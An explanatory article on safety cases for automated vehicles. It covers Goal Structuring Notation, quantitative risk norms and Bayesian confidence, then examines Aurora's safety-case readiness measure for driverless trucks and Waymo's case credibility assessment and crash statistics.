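# Quantitative confidence in safety cases for automated driving

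## Safety cases for automated vehicles and the meaning of confidence

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers in the nuclear, rail and defence industries have long written safety cases. Developers of automated vehicles now write them too, partly because European Union regulation and several standards call for them. These vehicles have an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that does the whole driving task without human supervision under the conditions it is designed for. Those conditions, including roads, weather and speeds, make up its operational design domain (ODD).

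A safety case gives a conclusion and the reasons for it, but usually no measure of how strongly the reasons support the conclusion. Researchers and at least one trucking company have tried to supply that measure as a number called confidence, which is an assessor's degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that a claim is true. Confidence is easy to mistake for risk, which is how often harm of a given severity happens, for example fatal crashes per mile. Evidence can leave no doubt that a vehicle is dangerous, or be too weak to show that a very safe one is safe.

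### A small argument about pedestrians

Engineers often draw a safety argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) gives the current definition. A rectangle, called a "goal", contains a claim, which is a true-or-false statement. A circle, called a "solution", refers to a piece of evidence. A "strategy" may appear between a claim and its subclaims to explain the step between them, and context and assumptions are attached at the side. The table sets out a much simplified, invented argument for an ADS that has to brake for pedestrians.

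| Element | Statement | Attached to |
|---|---|---|
| G1, top claim | Inside its ODD, the ADS poses no unreasonable risk to pedestrians crossing its path | |
| C1, context | The ODD: city streets with limits up to 50 km/h, in daylight, without snow | G1 |
| S1, strategy | Argue over each step from seeing a pedestrian to stopping | G1 |
| A1, assumption | A failure to stop can only arise in one of these steps | S1 |
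| G2, subclaim | The ADS detects pedestrians early enough to stop | S1 |
| G3, subclaim | The ADS decides to brake whenever a detected pedestrian may enter its path | S1 |
| G4, subclaim | The brakes deliver the deceleration that the ADS commands | S1 |
| Sn1, evidence | Detection results on labelled test images | G2 |
| Sn2, evidence | Results from simulated crossings | G3 |
| Sn3, evidence | Brake tests on wet and dry roads | G4 |

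Whoever draws this diagram asserts that G2, G3 and G4 together suffice for G1, in the context C1 and provided that A1 holds. Nothing supports A1 because an assumption in GSN is a statement that the author chooses not to substantiate. The Working Group says plainly that GSN documents an argument someone asserts and that using it does not make the argument true, but the notation is useful because it lets readers see where to object.

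Published examples show how much larger the real task is. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) contains a safety case for an emergency brake that reacts to pedestrians, a driver-assistance function that does far less than an ADS. The top claim of its machine-learning argument covers only the pedestrian-recognition component, which is claimed to meet its allocated safety requirements within the ODD. For a whole autonomous system, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) offers a pattern that begins with the claim that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. The pattern splits that claim into safety inside the defined operating context and safety outside it, since a vehicle can leave its ODD unintentionally, for example in heavy snow. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025)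 addresses this situation in a case study of automated trucks running between hubs. It suggests monitoring how often the truck fails to detect snowfall, an example of a safety performance indicator (a measurement with a threshold, tied to a claim).

### Why driving is hard to argue about

Nobody can list in advance everything that a vehicle will meet on public roads. Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward a Harmonized Approach* that the requirements are therefore incomplete, and so are the tests built on them. Development can reduce the remaining risk but never remove it. The paper therefore defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and recommends this as the top claim, rather than any wording that might suggest zero risk.

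Learned components add another difficulty. Developers use neural networks to find pedestrians in camera images because nobody has managed to write rules that pick out a person from pixels. Testers normally check software against its specification, but there is no full specification for G2. High scores on a set of test images are evidence only about those images, so the safety case also needs an argument that the results carry over to the streets of the ODD.

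The events that matter most are also rare. Simon Burton, a safety director at Bosch, wrote in the University of York's *How safe is safe enough?* (2020) that showing from accident statistics alone that an ADS matches an average driver would take hundreds of millions or even billions of test kilometres, and that developers would have to repeat them after every change to the system. Even a good average would not be enough. Burton gives the example of an ADS that is more likely than it should be to misclassify highway construction workers, and therefore to hit them. Such collisions would hardly show in statistics that include many kilometres of empty motorway, but neither a court nor the public would be likely to tolerate them.

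Four standards shape what goes into a safety case. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. Engineers identify hazards, rate them by severity, exposure and controllability, and derive top-level safety requirements called safety goals. ISO 21448, known as SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), covers systems that work as built but whose sensors or algorithms fall short in some situations. It focuses on the residual risk in known and unknown scenarios. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles, and Loba and colleagues find support in it for their view that work products are not enough without a dedicated argument. UL 4600 gives criteria for judging whether the safety case of an autonomous product is acceptable, but no process for constructing the argument.

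### Risk as a number inside a claim

The hazard analysis in ISO 26262 assumes a human driver, and *The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) departs from it on this point. If a fault limits braking to 4 m/s² on dry asphalt and a human is driving, an analyst can look up how often drivers need to brake much harder than that. An ADS informed of the fault can slow down earlier and keep more distance, so the frequency of hard braking depends on the system under analysis. Treating that frequency as a given input risks a circular argument. The analyst would also have to list a practically infinite number of situations.

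Their alternative is to begin with outcomes. A quantitative risk norm sets a maximum frequency for each class of consequence, such as light injury, moderate injury and death. Near misses and dented bodywork can have classes as well. Engineers then sort every conceivable incident into types that do not overlap. As an example, the paper proposes three types for pedestrians and other vulnerable road users: passing within a metre at more than 10 km/h, a collision below 10 km/h, and a collision between 10 and 70 km/h. Each type has its own maximum frequency, and staying below it becomes a safety goal.

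The budget balances if, for each consequence class j,

f(j,1) + f(j,2) + … + f(j,n) < F(j)

where f(j,k) is the frequency with which incidents of type k lead to consequences of class j, and F(j) is the limit for that class. Suppose that the norm allows fewer than 10 moderate injuries per billion operating hours. Designers have allotted 20 low-speed collisions per billion hours, of which 30% cause moderate injury, and 10 faster collisions, of which half do. The sum is 6 + 5 = 11, which is over budget. Cutting the allowance for low-speed collisions to 16 brings the sum down to 4.8 + 5 = 9.8, at the price of a stricter safety goal. (All these figures are invented. The 30% share comes from the paper, whose own numbers are illustrative too.)

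The incident types cover everything by construction, so a developer can show that the list of safety goals is complete, which is very hard with a list of situations. The developer still needs proof that the vehicle stays within its limits, and accident data to split each incident type across the injury classes. Warg and colleagues leave the choice of limits to society and the state of the art. They concede that writing down how many people a vehicle may injure or kill per operating hour may seem controversial, but argue that present standards contain the same judgement in a less visible form.

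Burton, writing for the University of York, draws a different conclusion from the problem with averages, that top claims should describe safe driving behaviour in words, with statistics as supporting evidence. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Warg and colleagues also reject a budget that would be met on average while all the deaths fell on children. The norm allows a separate incident type for any group of road users the ADS can tell apart from others, such as construction workers in reflective clothing. But it cannot protect a group that nobody thought to separate out. Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues later proposed, in *A Methodology for Runtime Assessment of the Quantitative Risk Norm for ADSs*, making the comparison with the norm during driving, so that the ADS can change its tactical decisions when the estimated probability of some consequence is too high.

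### Confidence as a number about a claim

Every number in a risk norm is part of a claim about vehicles on roads, such as "fewer than x fatal crashes per mile", which is either true or false. An assessor who adds "we are 95% sure of it" is stating confidence in that claim. Two assessors with different evidence may have different confidence in the same claim about the same vehicle without either making a mistake. The remaining 5% is the assessor's doubt about the claim. It does not mean that 5% of trips end badly, and it does not indicate how far the crash rate is above x if the claim is false.

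The two numbers express different kinds of uncertainty, which Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) distinguish in *Confidence*. A failure rate expresses uncertainty in the world, since even an engineer who knew a vehicle's exact crash rate could not tell whether it would crash tomorrow. Confidence expresses uncertainty about the world, or epistemic uncertainty. In practice nobody knows the exact crash rate, because test data are limited, models rest on assumptions and arguments have weak steps. More testing can reduce epistemic uncertainty without changing the vehicle, whereas a better braking system changes the risk itself. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, hold that it is rarely possible to be certain of a safety claim.

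Writers sometimes combine a limit on a property and the confidence in that limit in a single statement. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition of a claim from the standards literature that includes both a limit on the value of some property and a limit on the uncertainty that the value falls within it. "With 95% confidence, fewer than x fatal crashes per mile" fits that definition. Readers still have to separate the crash rate from the confidence level, because the two depend on different evidence.

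For a decision, though, both halves count. Bloomfield and colleagues show this with a system that must act on demand, as a shutdown system does. Let an expert have doubt d that the probability of failure on demand is below p. The most pessimistic reading is that the probability is exactly p if the expert is right, and that the system fails every time if the expert is wrong. The chance of failure on the next demand is then at most

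(1 − d) × p + d × 1 = d + p − dp

Suppose the system needs a failure probability of no more than 1 in 1,000. By this formula, a case for 1 in 10,000, ten times better than necessary, leaves very little margin for doubt, though engineers sometimes reason that the margin is comfortable. Because d can be no larger than about 0.0009, the expert must be 99.91% confident in the stronger claim. If the requirement is 1 in 100,000, the expert needs more than 99.999% confidence, and the paper remarks that other people would not believe anyone who claimed to be that confident.

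Much of that severity comes from the assumption that a wrong claim means certain failure. Bloomfield and colleagues mention a milder assumption, that the expert is wrong by a factor of 100 at most, but warn that it is harder to defend. Under this assumption, if a claim of 1 in 10,000 is wrong, the failure probability is still at most 1 in 100, so the same requirement of 1 in 1,000 calls for only about 91% confidence in the claim. The failure probability if the claim is false may therefore matter more than a further small gain in confidence that it is true.

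Less extreme assumptions lead to a similar result. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, grades safety functions by integrity level, and level 2 corresponds to a failure probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. In one of the paper's models, an assessor's most likely value is 0.003, well inside level 2, but the assessor's beliefs have a long tail towards worse values. Once confidence in level 2 or better drops to about 67%, the average failure probability reaches 0.01, the border with the lower level 1. The team also asked 12 experts to judge a real case study. Three gave the system a very high failure rate. The other nine were about 90% confident that it reached level 2, but their beliefs also implied an average on the border with level 1. Twelve people are too few to establish how experts in general behave, but the result makes the model's long tail plausible.

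In British safety practice, risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. A study group on computers in the nuclear industry, which included two of the paper's authors, recommended a companion principle that assessors should be as confident as reasonably practicable that the claim is true. Regulators had not adopted it by 2007.

### Where confidence comes from

In the pedestrian example, the argument from brake tests and detection results up to G1 is about risk, specifically how the design keeps the vehicle from hitting people. An assessor will also ask whether the test images resemble the streets in the ODD and whether the people who labelled them overlooked pedestrians. The answers belong in a confidence argument, which gives the reasons for believing the evidence and the steps of the main argument. Loba and colleagues consider separating the two arguments a key to a compelling case,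 since a reader can then follow the chain from hazard to safeguard without also having to read the justification for every test.

GSN marks the connection with a small black square, called an assurance claim point, on a link or on a reference to a document. A square on the link between G2 and Sn1 would lead to an argument that the test images are representative. Hawkins and colleagues put these points on the description of the operating context and on the list of hazardous scenarios, where nothing lower in the tree could correct an omission. Burton gives a more temporary reason in the University of York's *Making the case for safety* (2020). Standards and best practice for automated driving are still in development, so an assessor cannot assume that the usual evidence is the right evidence.

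Confidence also depends on how well a case withstands challenges. A defeater is a reason to think that a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of the argument is wrong. Suppose someone discovers that the test images contain hardly any children. In GSN, the critic draws a dashed arrow to the challenged part, and a cross marks any part that is defeated. The Assurance Case Working Group warns critics to challenge the right part. If the detection results are accurate for the images tested, the fault is in the link from Sn1 to G2, and crossing out Sn1 would discard sound evidence. The developer may challenge the defeater in turn, for instance by producing a separate test with children.

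Herd and colleagues observe that GSN has no rule for deriving confidence in the top claim, and that it leaves the inputs to such a rule to expert judgement, including whether a claim needs all of its subclaims or only one and how far two pieces of evidence depend on each other. Quantifying confidence therefore requires adding a method of calculation to GSN, and most proposed methods build on probability or extend it.

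The probability in question is subjective. It measures how strongly a person believes something in the light of what that person knows, and so it can apply to a claim that is simply true or false. (The "confidence level" of classical statistics is a different thing: it describes how often a procedure would give a correct bound over many repetitions.) Bloomfield and colleagues choose this reading because it allows test data and expert opinion to enter the same calculation. The rule for revising such a belief is Bayes' theorem. For a claim C and new evidence E,

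P(C given E) = P(E given C) × P(C) / [P(E given C) × P(C) + P(E given not-C) × P(not-C)]

P(C) is the prior, the confidence held before the evidence came in, and P(C given E) is the posterior, the confidence afterwards.

Suppose an assessor starts with confidence 0.5 in the claim C that the detector misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 pedestrians in its ODD. The detector would pass a certain test campaign with probability 0.9 if C is true and 0.3 if C is false. The assessor's confidence in C rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75 if the detector passes and drops to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.35) = 0.125 if it fails. A colleague who started at 0.9 would end at about 0.96 after the same pass, so the result still depends on the prior.

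The figure of 0.3 deserves as much scrutiny as the prior. If a poor detector were as likely to pass the campaign as a good one, a pass would provide no evidence about C, and confidence would stay at 0.5. Repeating a test raises the same problem. A pass in a second, independent and equally demanding campaign raises confidence from 0.75 to 0.9. But rerunning the unchanged detector on the same images would produce a pass whether or not C is true, so confidence should remain at 0.75.

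## What Aurora's closed safety case for driverless trucks leaves unsaid

Aurora Innovation, based in Pittsburgh, develops an ADS for heavy trucks called the Aurora Driver. It promised not to run trucks without a human driver until it had closed its safety case, meaning that it had accepted the evidence for every claim in the case. Before then, Aurora published the percentage of the case that was complete, which measures finished work rather than confidence that the trucks are safe. The figure reached 100% in April 2025, and driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston began the same month.

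### From one claim to almost 500

Aurora derives a separate safety case for each vehicle and use from a general framework of claims, and has published the framework's top four levels. The top claim is "Aurora's self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads". *Welcome to Safety Case 101* (2022) explains that "acceptably safe" means some risk always remains, but too little to endanger people significantly in everyday life. Unlike the risk norm of Warg and colleagues, this explanation sets no maximum frequency of injuries or deaths. Five claims, which Aurora calls principles, support the top claim.

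| Principle | What Aurora claims | Examples of what it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Proficient | The vehicle is acceptably safe in normal operation | Driving skills, testing |
| Fail-safe | It remains acceptably safe when something breaks | Detecting a damaged sensor, stopping safely |
| Continuously improving | Aurora evaluates and resolves every potential issue it identifies that poses an unreasonable risk | Safety performance indicators from fleet data |
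| Resilient | The vehicle is acceptably safe under foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events | Cybersecurity |
| Trustworthy | The company itself deserves trust | Safety culture, outside review, openness with regulators |

Further down, the claims become more specific, and the lowest ones rest directly on evidence. Which claims apply depends on how the truck is used. For example, when an operator sits in the cab, Aurora claims that only qualified operators have access to the vehicles and their keys. A driverless truck doesn't need that claim, but it needs others. An operator can take over and stop the truck after a sensor failure, whereas for a driverless truck Aurora needs evidence that it can stop safely by itself. According to Aurora (2022), a case for public roads has about 200 claims with an operator on board and almost 500 without one.

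Aurora's *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* (2021) distinguishes two forms of evidence. Product evidence includes specifications, test plans and test results, such as those from a brake test. Process evidence, such as an audit confirming that the testers followed their procedure, shows that people produced those documents systematically, with enough rigour, review and independence. Aurora requires both forms in the same case, whereas Loba and colleagues would put the audit in a separate confidence argument.

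According to Aurora's *Getting Ready for Driverless Operations*, the company first decides what evidence would satisfy a claim, which it calls the "definition of done". Teams then assemble the evidence. Employees called Safety Case Leads assess it, may demand more, and close the claim once the evidence meets the definition. A Safety Review Board of senior leaders and executives can approve operations within the scope of a completed case, restrict them or postpone them. For the first driverless launch, chief executive Chris Urmson and experts from the safety, engineering, business, legal and product teams also conducted a final review, in which they could re-examine the evidence before giving the go-ahead.

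### The Autonomy Readiness Measure

When Aurora (2022) announced its Autonomy Readiness Measure in September of that year, it described the figure as the percentage of safety case claims completed. The first published value came with a different definition. Aurora's *First Quarter 2023 Shareholder Letter* (2023) calls it "a weighted measure of completeness across all claims" in the case for the Dallas to Houston route. The natural reading is

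measure = total weight of the closed claims / total weight of all claims

but the definition includes neither the weights nor the reasons for them. The same letter has one clue, that the measure reflects the percentage of work needed to get from one milestone, "Feature Complete", to the next, "Aurora Driver Ready". At the first, the software had every capability Aurora thought necessary for the route. At the second, validation would be complete and the Aurora Driver's part of the case closed. This suggests that Aurora weights claims by effort, though the description does not quite fit the numbers. The measure already stood at 44% when the Aurora Driver became Feature Complete, and Aurora expected it to be at about 95%, not 100%, at the second milestone.

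Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2023 Shareholder Letter* (2024) explains that the missing 5% belonged to claims about the truck. A driverless truck needs backup braking, steering and power because nobody in the cab can step in when the main systems fail. On Aurora's early estimate, the case could be about 95% complete before the company had closed the claims about the truck. The 5% may be a fair estimate of the work involved, but it would be absurd as a measure of how much safety depends on the truck, and nothing suggests that Aurora meant it as one.

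| Date | Measure | What Aurora described as unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| End of March 2023 | 44% | Refinement and validation of the complete set of driving capabilities |
| Mid-January 2024 | 93% | Claims to close jointly for the Aurora Driver and the truck |
| End of October 2024 | 97% | Parts of surface-street driving, rarer construction situations, a few vehicle claims about redundant systems |
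| End of January 2025 | 99% | The last software and vehicle claims |
| April 2025 | 100% | None |

The measure rose by 49 points in nine and a half months and then took about 15 months to gain the last seven. Aurora had planned to launch by the end of 2024, but in its *Third Quarter 2024 Shareholder Letter* (2024), which gives the 97% figure, it moved the date to April 2025 because it now had a clearer view of how long the remaining validation would take. The percentage was therefore a poor guide even to the launch date. Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2024 Shareholder Letter* (2025) reports that closing several software claims raised the measure to 99%, but does not identify the claims.

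In the same letters, Aurora published a second percentage, the Autonomy Performance Indicator, the share of commercial miles that needed no on-site support. It was 96% in the first quarter of 2023. It does not measure safety either. A flat tyre counts against it, but remote assistance and operator interventions that Aurora later judges unnecessary do not. Aurora said from the start that on-road performance alone would not determine the launch.

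### The launch and the operations since

Aurora began regular driverless runs on 27 April 2025, delivering for Uber Freight and the carrier Hirschbach. According to its *First Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025), Aurora had validated one route, in daytime and clear weather, with two types of trailer. By October, according to its *3Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2025), five driverless trucks were running regularly on two routes, and the total had passed 100,000 driverless miles. In February 2026 Aurora (2026) announced an expansion to ten routes and a fourth software release. It had validated night driving with the second release and the route to El Paso with the third.

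Aurora's *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reports a much larger figure, more than 4.5 million commercial miles by the end of January 2026, but this includes miles driven with an operator supervising, so it is not a count of driverless miles. Aurora's *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reports that in the spring the company was preparing to drive into customers' yards and had begun supervised tests at weigh stations and fuel stops. With its second-quarter results, Aurora (2026) announced second-generation hardware on a new driverless truck platform and said it could put hundreds of driverless trucks on the road that year.

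The case that Aurora closed in April 2025 did not cover night driving or the new truck. Aurora says it built the case so that each extension needs only incremental validation. That is reasonable for claims that carry over, such as those about staff training, but someone has to judge which old test results still apply to new hardware. The completion percentage doesn't help with that judgment, because its meaning depends on the scope of the case. Suppose a case has 100 claims of equal weight and the three open ones all concern night driving. If the developer restricts the trucks to daytime, those claims drop out and the case goes from 97% to 100% complete without any new evidence. The restriction is legitimate, because a truck that doesn't drive at night needs no evidence about night driving, but a reader who sees only the percentage cannot tell whether the developer gathered more evidence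 or narrowed the scope.

### Two cases, both 97% complete

Suppose two hypothetical safety cases for driverless trucks each have 100 claims of equal weight, of which 97 are closed. In the first, the open claims are about the format of maintenance records at one terminal, a refresher course for office staff and a list of contacts at fire departments along the route. In the second, the developer has yet to show that the backup brakes can stop a loaded truck, that the ADS detects a failure of the main brakes in time, and that it can then find a safe place to stop.

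An assessor who accepts the closed claims might be 95% confident that the first truck is acceptably safe, because the effect on crashes would be small even if all three open claims were false. The second truck cannot be acceptably safe unless its backup brakes work. An assessor who is only 60% confident that they work can be at most 60% confident that the truck is acceptably safe, however good the evidence for the other 97 claims.

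The consequences for risk also depend on how many trucks are on the road. Suppose that the main brakes fail once in 10 million miles and that the backup then fails half the time. A fleet of 200 trucks, each driving 100,000 miles a year, would have about one truck a year that cannot brake. With five trucks it would happen about once in 40 years, so a small fleet could operate for a long time without anyone noticing the problem. (These figures are invented, like the cases.)

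Aurora's rule of waiting for 100% would keep the second truck off the road, or at least keep an operator in it. This is an important advantage, particularly as Aurora's own open claims at 97% included some about redundant systems. But once every claim is closed, strong and weak cases get the same score. A third developer might close all 100 claims with results from a simulator that nobody had compared with a real truck. That case would be 100% complete but would deserve less confidence than the first one at 97%.

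### What the argument leaves to judgement

A safety case written in words usually does not state how strong each piece of evidence is, how much each claim matters, how small doubts add up, how far trust should fall when a subclaim fails, or how much evidence is enough. The people who close the claims must have some view on all of this, but readers of the finished argument see only that the claims were closed.

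Two of Aurora's published results support its claim of proficiency without indicating how strongly. The company simulated fatal collisions that human drivers had caused on Interstate 45, with the Aurora Driver in place of the vehicle that started each one, and found that none of them would have happened. This is good evidence that the Aurora Driver avoids certain human mistakes, provided that the simulation is realistic. It is much weaker evidence about mistakes that only an ADS would make, because human crashes don't include those. Aurora also invited J. J. Keller and Roadmaster, two companies that train commercial truck drivers, to assess the system as they would a person. They found that it met or exceeded the standard. But an examiner can assume that a human candidate has many abilities the test does not cover, such as recognising a child in an unusual costume, and cannot assume the same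 of an ADS. In *A Blueprint for AV Safety* (2023), Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, introduced a separate procedure for judging the credibility of its arguments and evidence.

The importance of each claim is just as hard to see. The five principles appear side by side, although failing brakes, unlike poor relations with a regulator, can kill someone directly. Weighting claims by effort would not fix this, since a claim that takes months of paperwork may matter less than one that a few days of brake tests can settle.

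With almost 500 claims, small doubts can also add up. Suppose the top claim holds only if all of 500 subclaims hold, and an assessor has a doubt of 0.1% about each. The total doubt could be anywhere from 0.1%, if a single hidden flaw would make all the subclaims false together, to 50%, if no two could be false at once. The tree of claims does not show where the total falls in this range, because that depends on what the subclaims have in common, such as a simulator or a test team.

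If trucks already on the road were found to overlook a certain temporary sign, a closed claim could turn out to be false. In a case with 500 claims of equal weight, reopening that claim would lower the completeness figure by 0.2 percentage points. Confidence might have to fall much further, because the tests that missed this fault may have missed others. The Safety Review Board can restrict or postpone operations, but its members cannot judge from the argument alone how serious the discovery is. When a test fails on a claim that is still open, completeness does not change, but the assessor's confidence should drop, as it did when the pedestrian detector failed its test campaign.

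Aurora defines early what evidence will be enough to support a claim, which makes it harder to lower the standard after disappointing results. However, most of that standard is not public. Aurora writes that it has done enough validation for a release when it can show "high performance" in a core capability and in the skills that contribute to it, but gives no figure for either. The people who judge the evidence also work for a company that has promised its investors a launch date. They may well be strict, but outsiders cannot check.

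### What words do better than a number

Readers can question a published argument in ways they cannot question a figure such as "99% complete". For instance, the claim of proficiency covers normal operation and the next claim covers faults and failures, so a reader may ask which one covers a truck that has no fault but meets an object nobody foresaw. In its 2021 explanation of the framework, Aurora assigned unusual situations and "corner cases" to proficiency, although the wording of the claim mentions only normal operation. A reader could usefully ask the company whether the claims further down really deal with such situations.

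Some important aspects of safety are also hard to measure. Aurora analyses interventions by its vehicle operators after the event, partly so that they can take control without fear of reprisal or of spoiling the performance figures. If operators hesitated, they would put people in danger, and the driving records would look better than they should. An assessor can investigate whether operators feel free to intervene through interviews, audits and past incidents, but there is no obvious failure rate for a safety culture. A figure such as "90% confident that the culture is sound" would be less informative than the reasons behind it. A qualitative case lets a developer give those reasons and revise them. In 2021 ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported that Nat Beuse, Aurora's head of safety, regarded the framework as a way of continuously reviewing the evidence rather than a static checklist.

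The value of these advantages depends on who can see the argument. The top four levels let outsiders question the structure of Aurora's framework, but not examine the evidence at the bottom. Axios's *How safe is safe enough?* points out that, without federal rules for automated driving, companies in the United States largely regulate themselves, and their voluntary safety reports vary in depth. Gatik, which develops automated trucks for short routes between warehouses and other sites, brought in a third-party auditor to validate its safety case. An auditor with access to the evidence can question individual test results as well as the overall structure, but without a stated standard of sufficiency must still decide how much evidence is enough.

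## How Waymo judges the credibility of its safety case

*Building a Credible Case for Safety*, by Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues at Waymo (2023), describes the company's Case Credibility Assessment. Aurora decides claim by claim how much evidence is enough. Waymo's assessment also covers the criteria themselves and the methods used to produce the evidence. Waymo publishes its crash record too, so outsiders can compare the company's judgement with how its cars later performed.

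### From hazards to acceptance criteria

The top claim of Waymo's safety case is that its service poses no unreasonable risk. Waymo sorts possible sources of harm into three groups. Architectural hazards come from the vehicle's design, such as a blind spot left by the placement of its sensors. Behavioural hazards come from how the vehicle drives, such as passing too close to a cyclist. Operational hazards come from the service around the vehicle, such as an intruder getting into a car. Waymo sets acceptance criteria with measurable targets for each group.

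One criterion rarely covers more than part of the problem. For driving behaviour, Waymo therefore records the reach of each criterion in five respects:

- how severe the possible harm is
- whether the ADS starts a conflict or responds to one
- whether the criterion concerns obeying traffic law, avoiding conflicts or avoiding collisions
- whether the ADS is fully working or degraded
- whether the criterion can judge single events or only totals

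Waymo gives collision avoidance testing as an example. The company tests the ADS in conflicts that other road users start and compares the outcomes with those of a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the road. To pass, the ADS has to do about as well as the model or better in each group of scenarios. A pass is evidence of how well the ADS avoids collisions when another road user starts the conflict and all of the ADS's systems are working. Conflicts that the ADS starts need a different criterion.

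### Argument, evidence and implementation

Waymo assesses the argument from the top down. Reviewers ask whether each criterion is reasonable, including its measure and its target. In the example, they would have to justify comparing the ADS with an attentive driver rather than an average one. They also ask whether the criteria together are enough to support the top claim, and whether the reasoning contains fallacies. If no criterion covered conflicts that the ADS starts, the argument would fail this check, however good the test results were.

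Waymo assesses the evidence from the bottom up, in two parts. The "confidence assessment" is about how rigorous the engineering behind a result was and how rigorously staff followed the process. The coverage assessment is about whether the tests are broad enough to represent the intended conditions. For collision avoidance testing, a reviewer might check that the simulated cars brake like real ones, that staff used the same procedure for every release, and that enough of the scenarios involve cyclists.

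Waymo also checks implementation, meaning whether the company does what the safety case describes. It uses internal audits, self-assessment and experience from its fleet, and it updates the case or its practices when they need improvement.

In the written case, each criterion has a claim with two subclaims: that the criterion is reasonable and that credible evidence shows the ADS meets it. Waymo sets out the argument in tables of prose, not in GSN. To counter confirmation bias, the tables have a column for limitations and another for counterarguments, where the writers must name alternatives and explain why they rejected them. These entries resemble defeaters, except that the developer's own staff write them. Favarò and colleagues caution that the quality of the argument does not establish whether the ADS is good or bad.

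### Twelve criteria and no figure for confidence

In May 2025 Waymo published *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025), which lists the twelve criteria the company applies before approving a release. The paper builds on methods from *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). Most of the criteria combine measurement with judgement.

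| Criterion | What Waymo counts or scores | What rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | Risk estimates against targets, share of analyses completed | Worst plausible harm, maturity of the analyses |
| Cybersecurity | Position in a matrix of possibility and impact | How difficult an attack would be and who might try it |
| Verification and validation | Requirements that have passed their tests | Risk from requirements that have not |
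| Collision avoidance testing | Outcomes against a reference driver, with a minimum score per scenario group | Choice of reference driver and scenarios |
| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles, by severity, against a human benchmark | Trust in the comparison, behaviour in specific interactions |
| Impeded progress | Rates of improper stops, slowing and stranded cars | Acceptable rates for the planned deployment |
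| Rules of the road | Test scores, violations per mile or successes per encounter | Interpretation of the rules, review of selected events |
| Vulnerable road users | Results from the other criteria for pedestrians, cyclists and similar groups | Overall assessment of the ADS near these people |
| High severity | Coverage of dangerous scenarios, rate at which new ones turn up | Confidence that few remain unknown |
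| Conservative severity estimates | Share of reported bugs dealt with | Worst plausible severity of each bug |
| Risk management | Open issues and time taken to resolve them | Likelihood and severity, approval of each issue |
| Field safety | No rate or score specified | Whether a new problem calls for action, health of the monitoring programme |

Four of the criteria depend mainly on a score or rate that Waymo compares with a target: collision avoidance, predicted collisions, impeded progress and rules of the road. Some of the other figures measure how much work is finished, much like Aurora's readiness percentage. The paper gives no targets, on the grounds that industry and regulators must first discuss which measures to use. For example, it says that Waymo counts traffic violations but not how many would delay a release.

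The owner of each method reports on the release, a steering committee of senior leaders drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The Board also approves the targets before the evaluation begins. It has no formula for combining the twelve results, and no criterion automatically outranks the others, although single events have blocked or restricted deployments. The Board can also approve a release with limits, for instance by leaving denser fog out of the ODD or capping the fleet's mileage. A mileage cap reduces the number of people who could be hurt if the Board has misjudged the risk per mile, though it doesn't change that risk.

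Waymo's "confidence assessment" is therefore a review of rigour, with no published scale, and yields neither a number for confidence nor a degree of belief. Some criteria use statistical confidence, such as the comparison of predicted collisions with the human benchmark, but there is no rule for deriving confidence in the top claim from that statistical confidence. Favarò and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a fully quantitative total of the risks from such different sources of harm is not currently achievable, and they did not propose a total for confidence either. Calculating one would also require estimating how far the methods share weaknesses, since a single simulator flaw could affect the several methods that use simulation.

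### The crash record through June 2026

Waymo reports on its Safety Impact page that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The benchmark comes from police-reported crashes of human-driven passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same areas. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and it includes crashes regardless of fault.

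| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals are calculated from those counts with an exact Poisson method, which accounts for random variation in the number of Waymo crashes but treats the benchmark as known. Waymo plots its own intervals using a related method that compares its crash rate with the benchmark rate.

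Errors in the benchmark may matter more than chance. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. Without the correction, the expected number of injury crashes would drop from 1,024 to about 700, and Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would drop from 82% to about 74%, which is still large. Waymo makes no such correction for the other two outcomes. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the result shows that Waymo's cars crash less than the traffic around them, which is an easier standard than a careful, sober driver.

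The advantage varies widely by crash type. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with the 404 predicted by the benchmark. For front-to-rear crashes, the numbers are 88 and 169. For head-on crashes that set off an airbag, they are 9 and 13, a difference that is not statistically significant. The earlier *Comparison of Waymo rider only crash rates by crash type*, which covers 56.7 million miles, estimates a 96% reduction in injury crashes at intersections, with a 95% interval from 87% to 99%.

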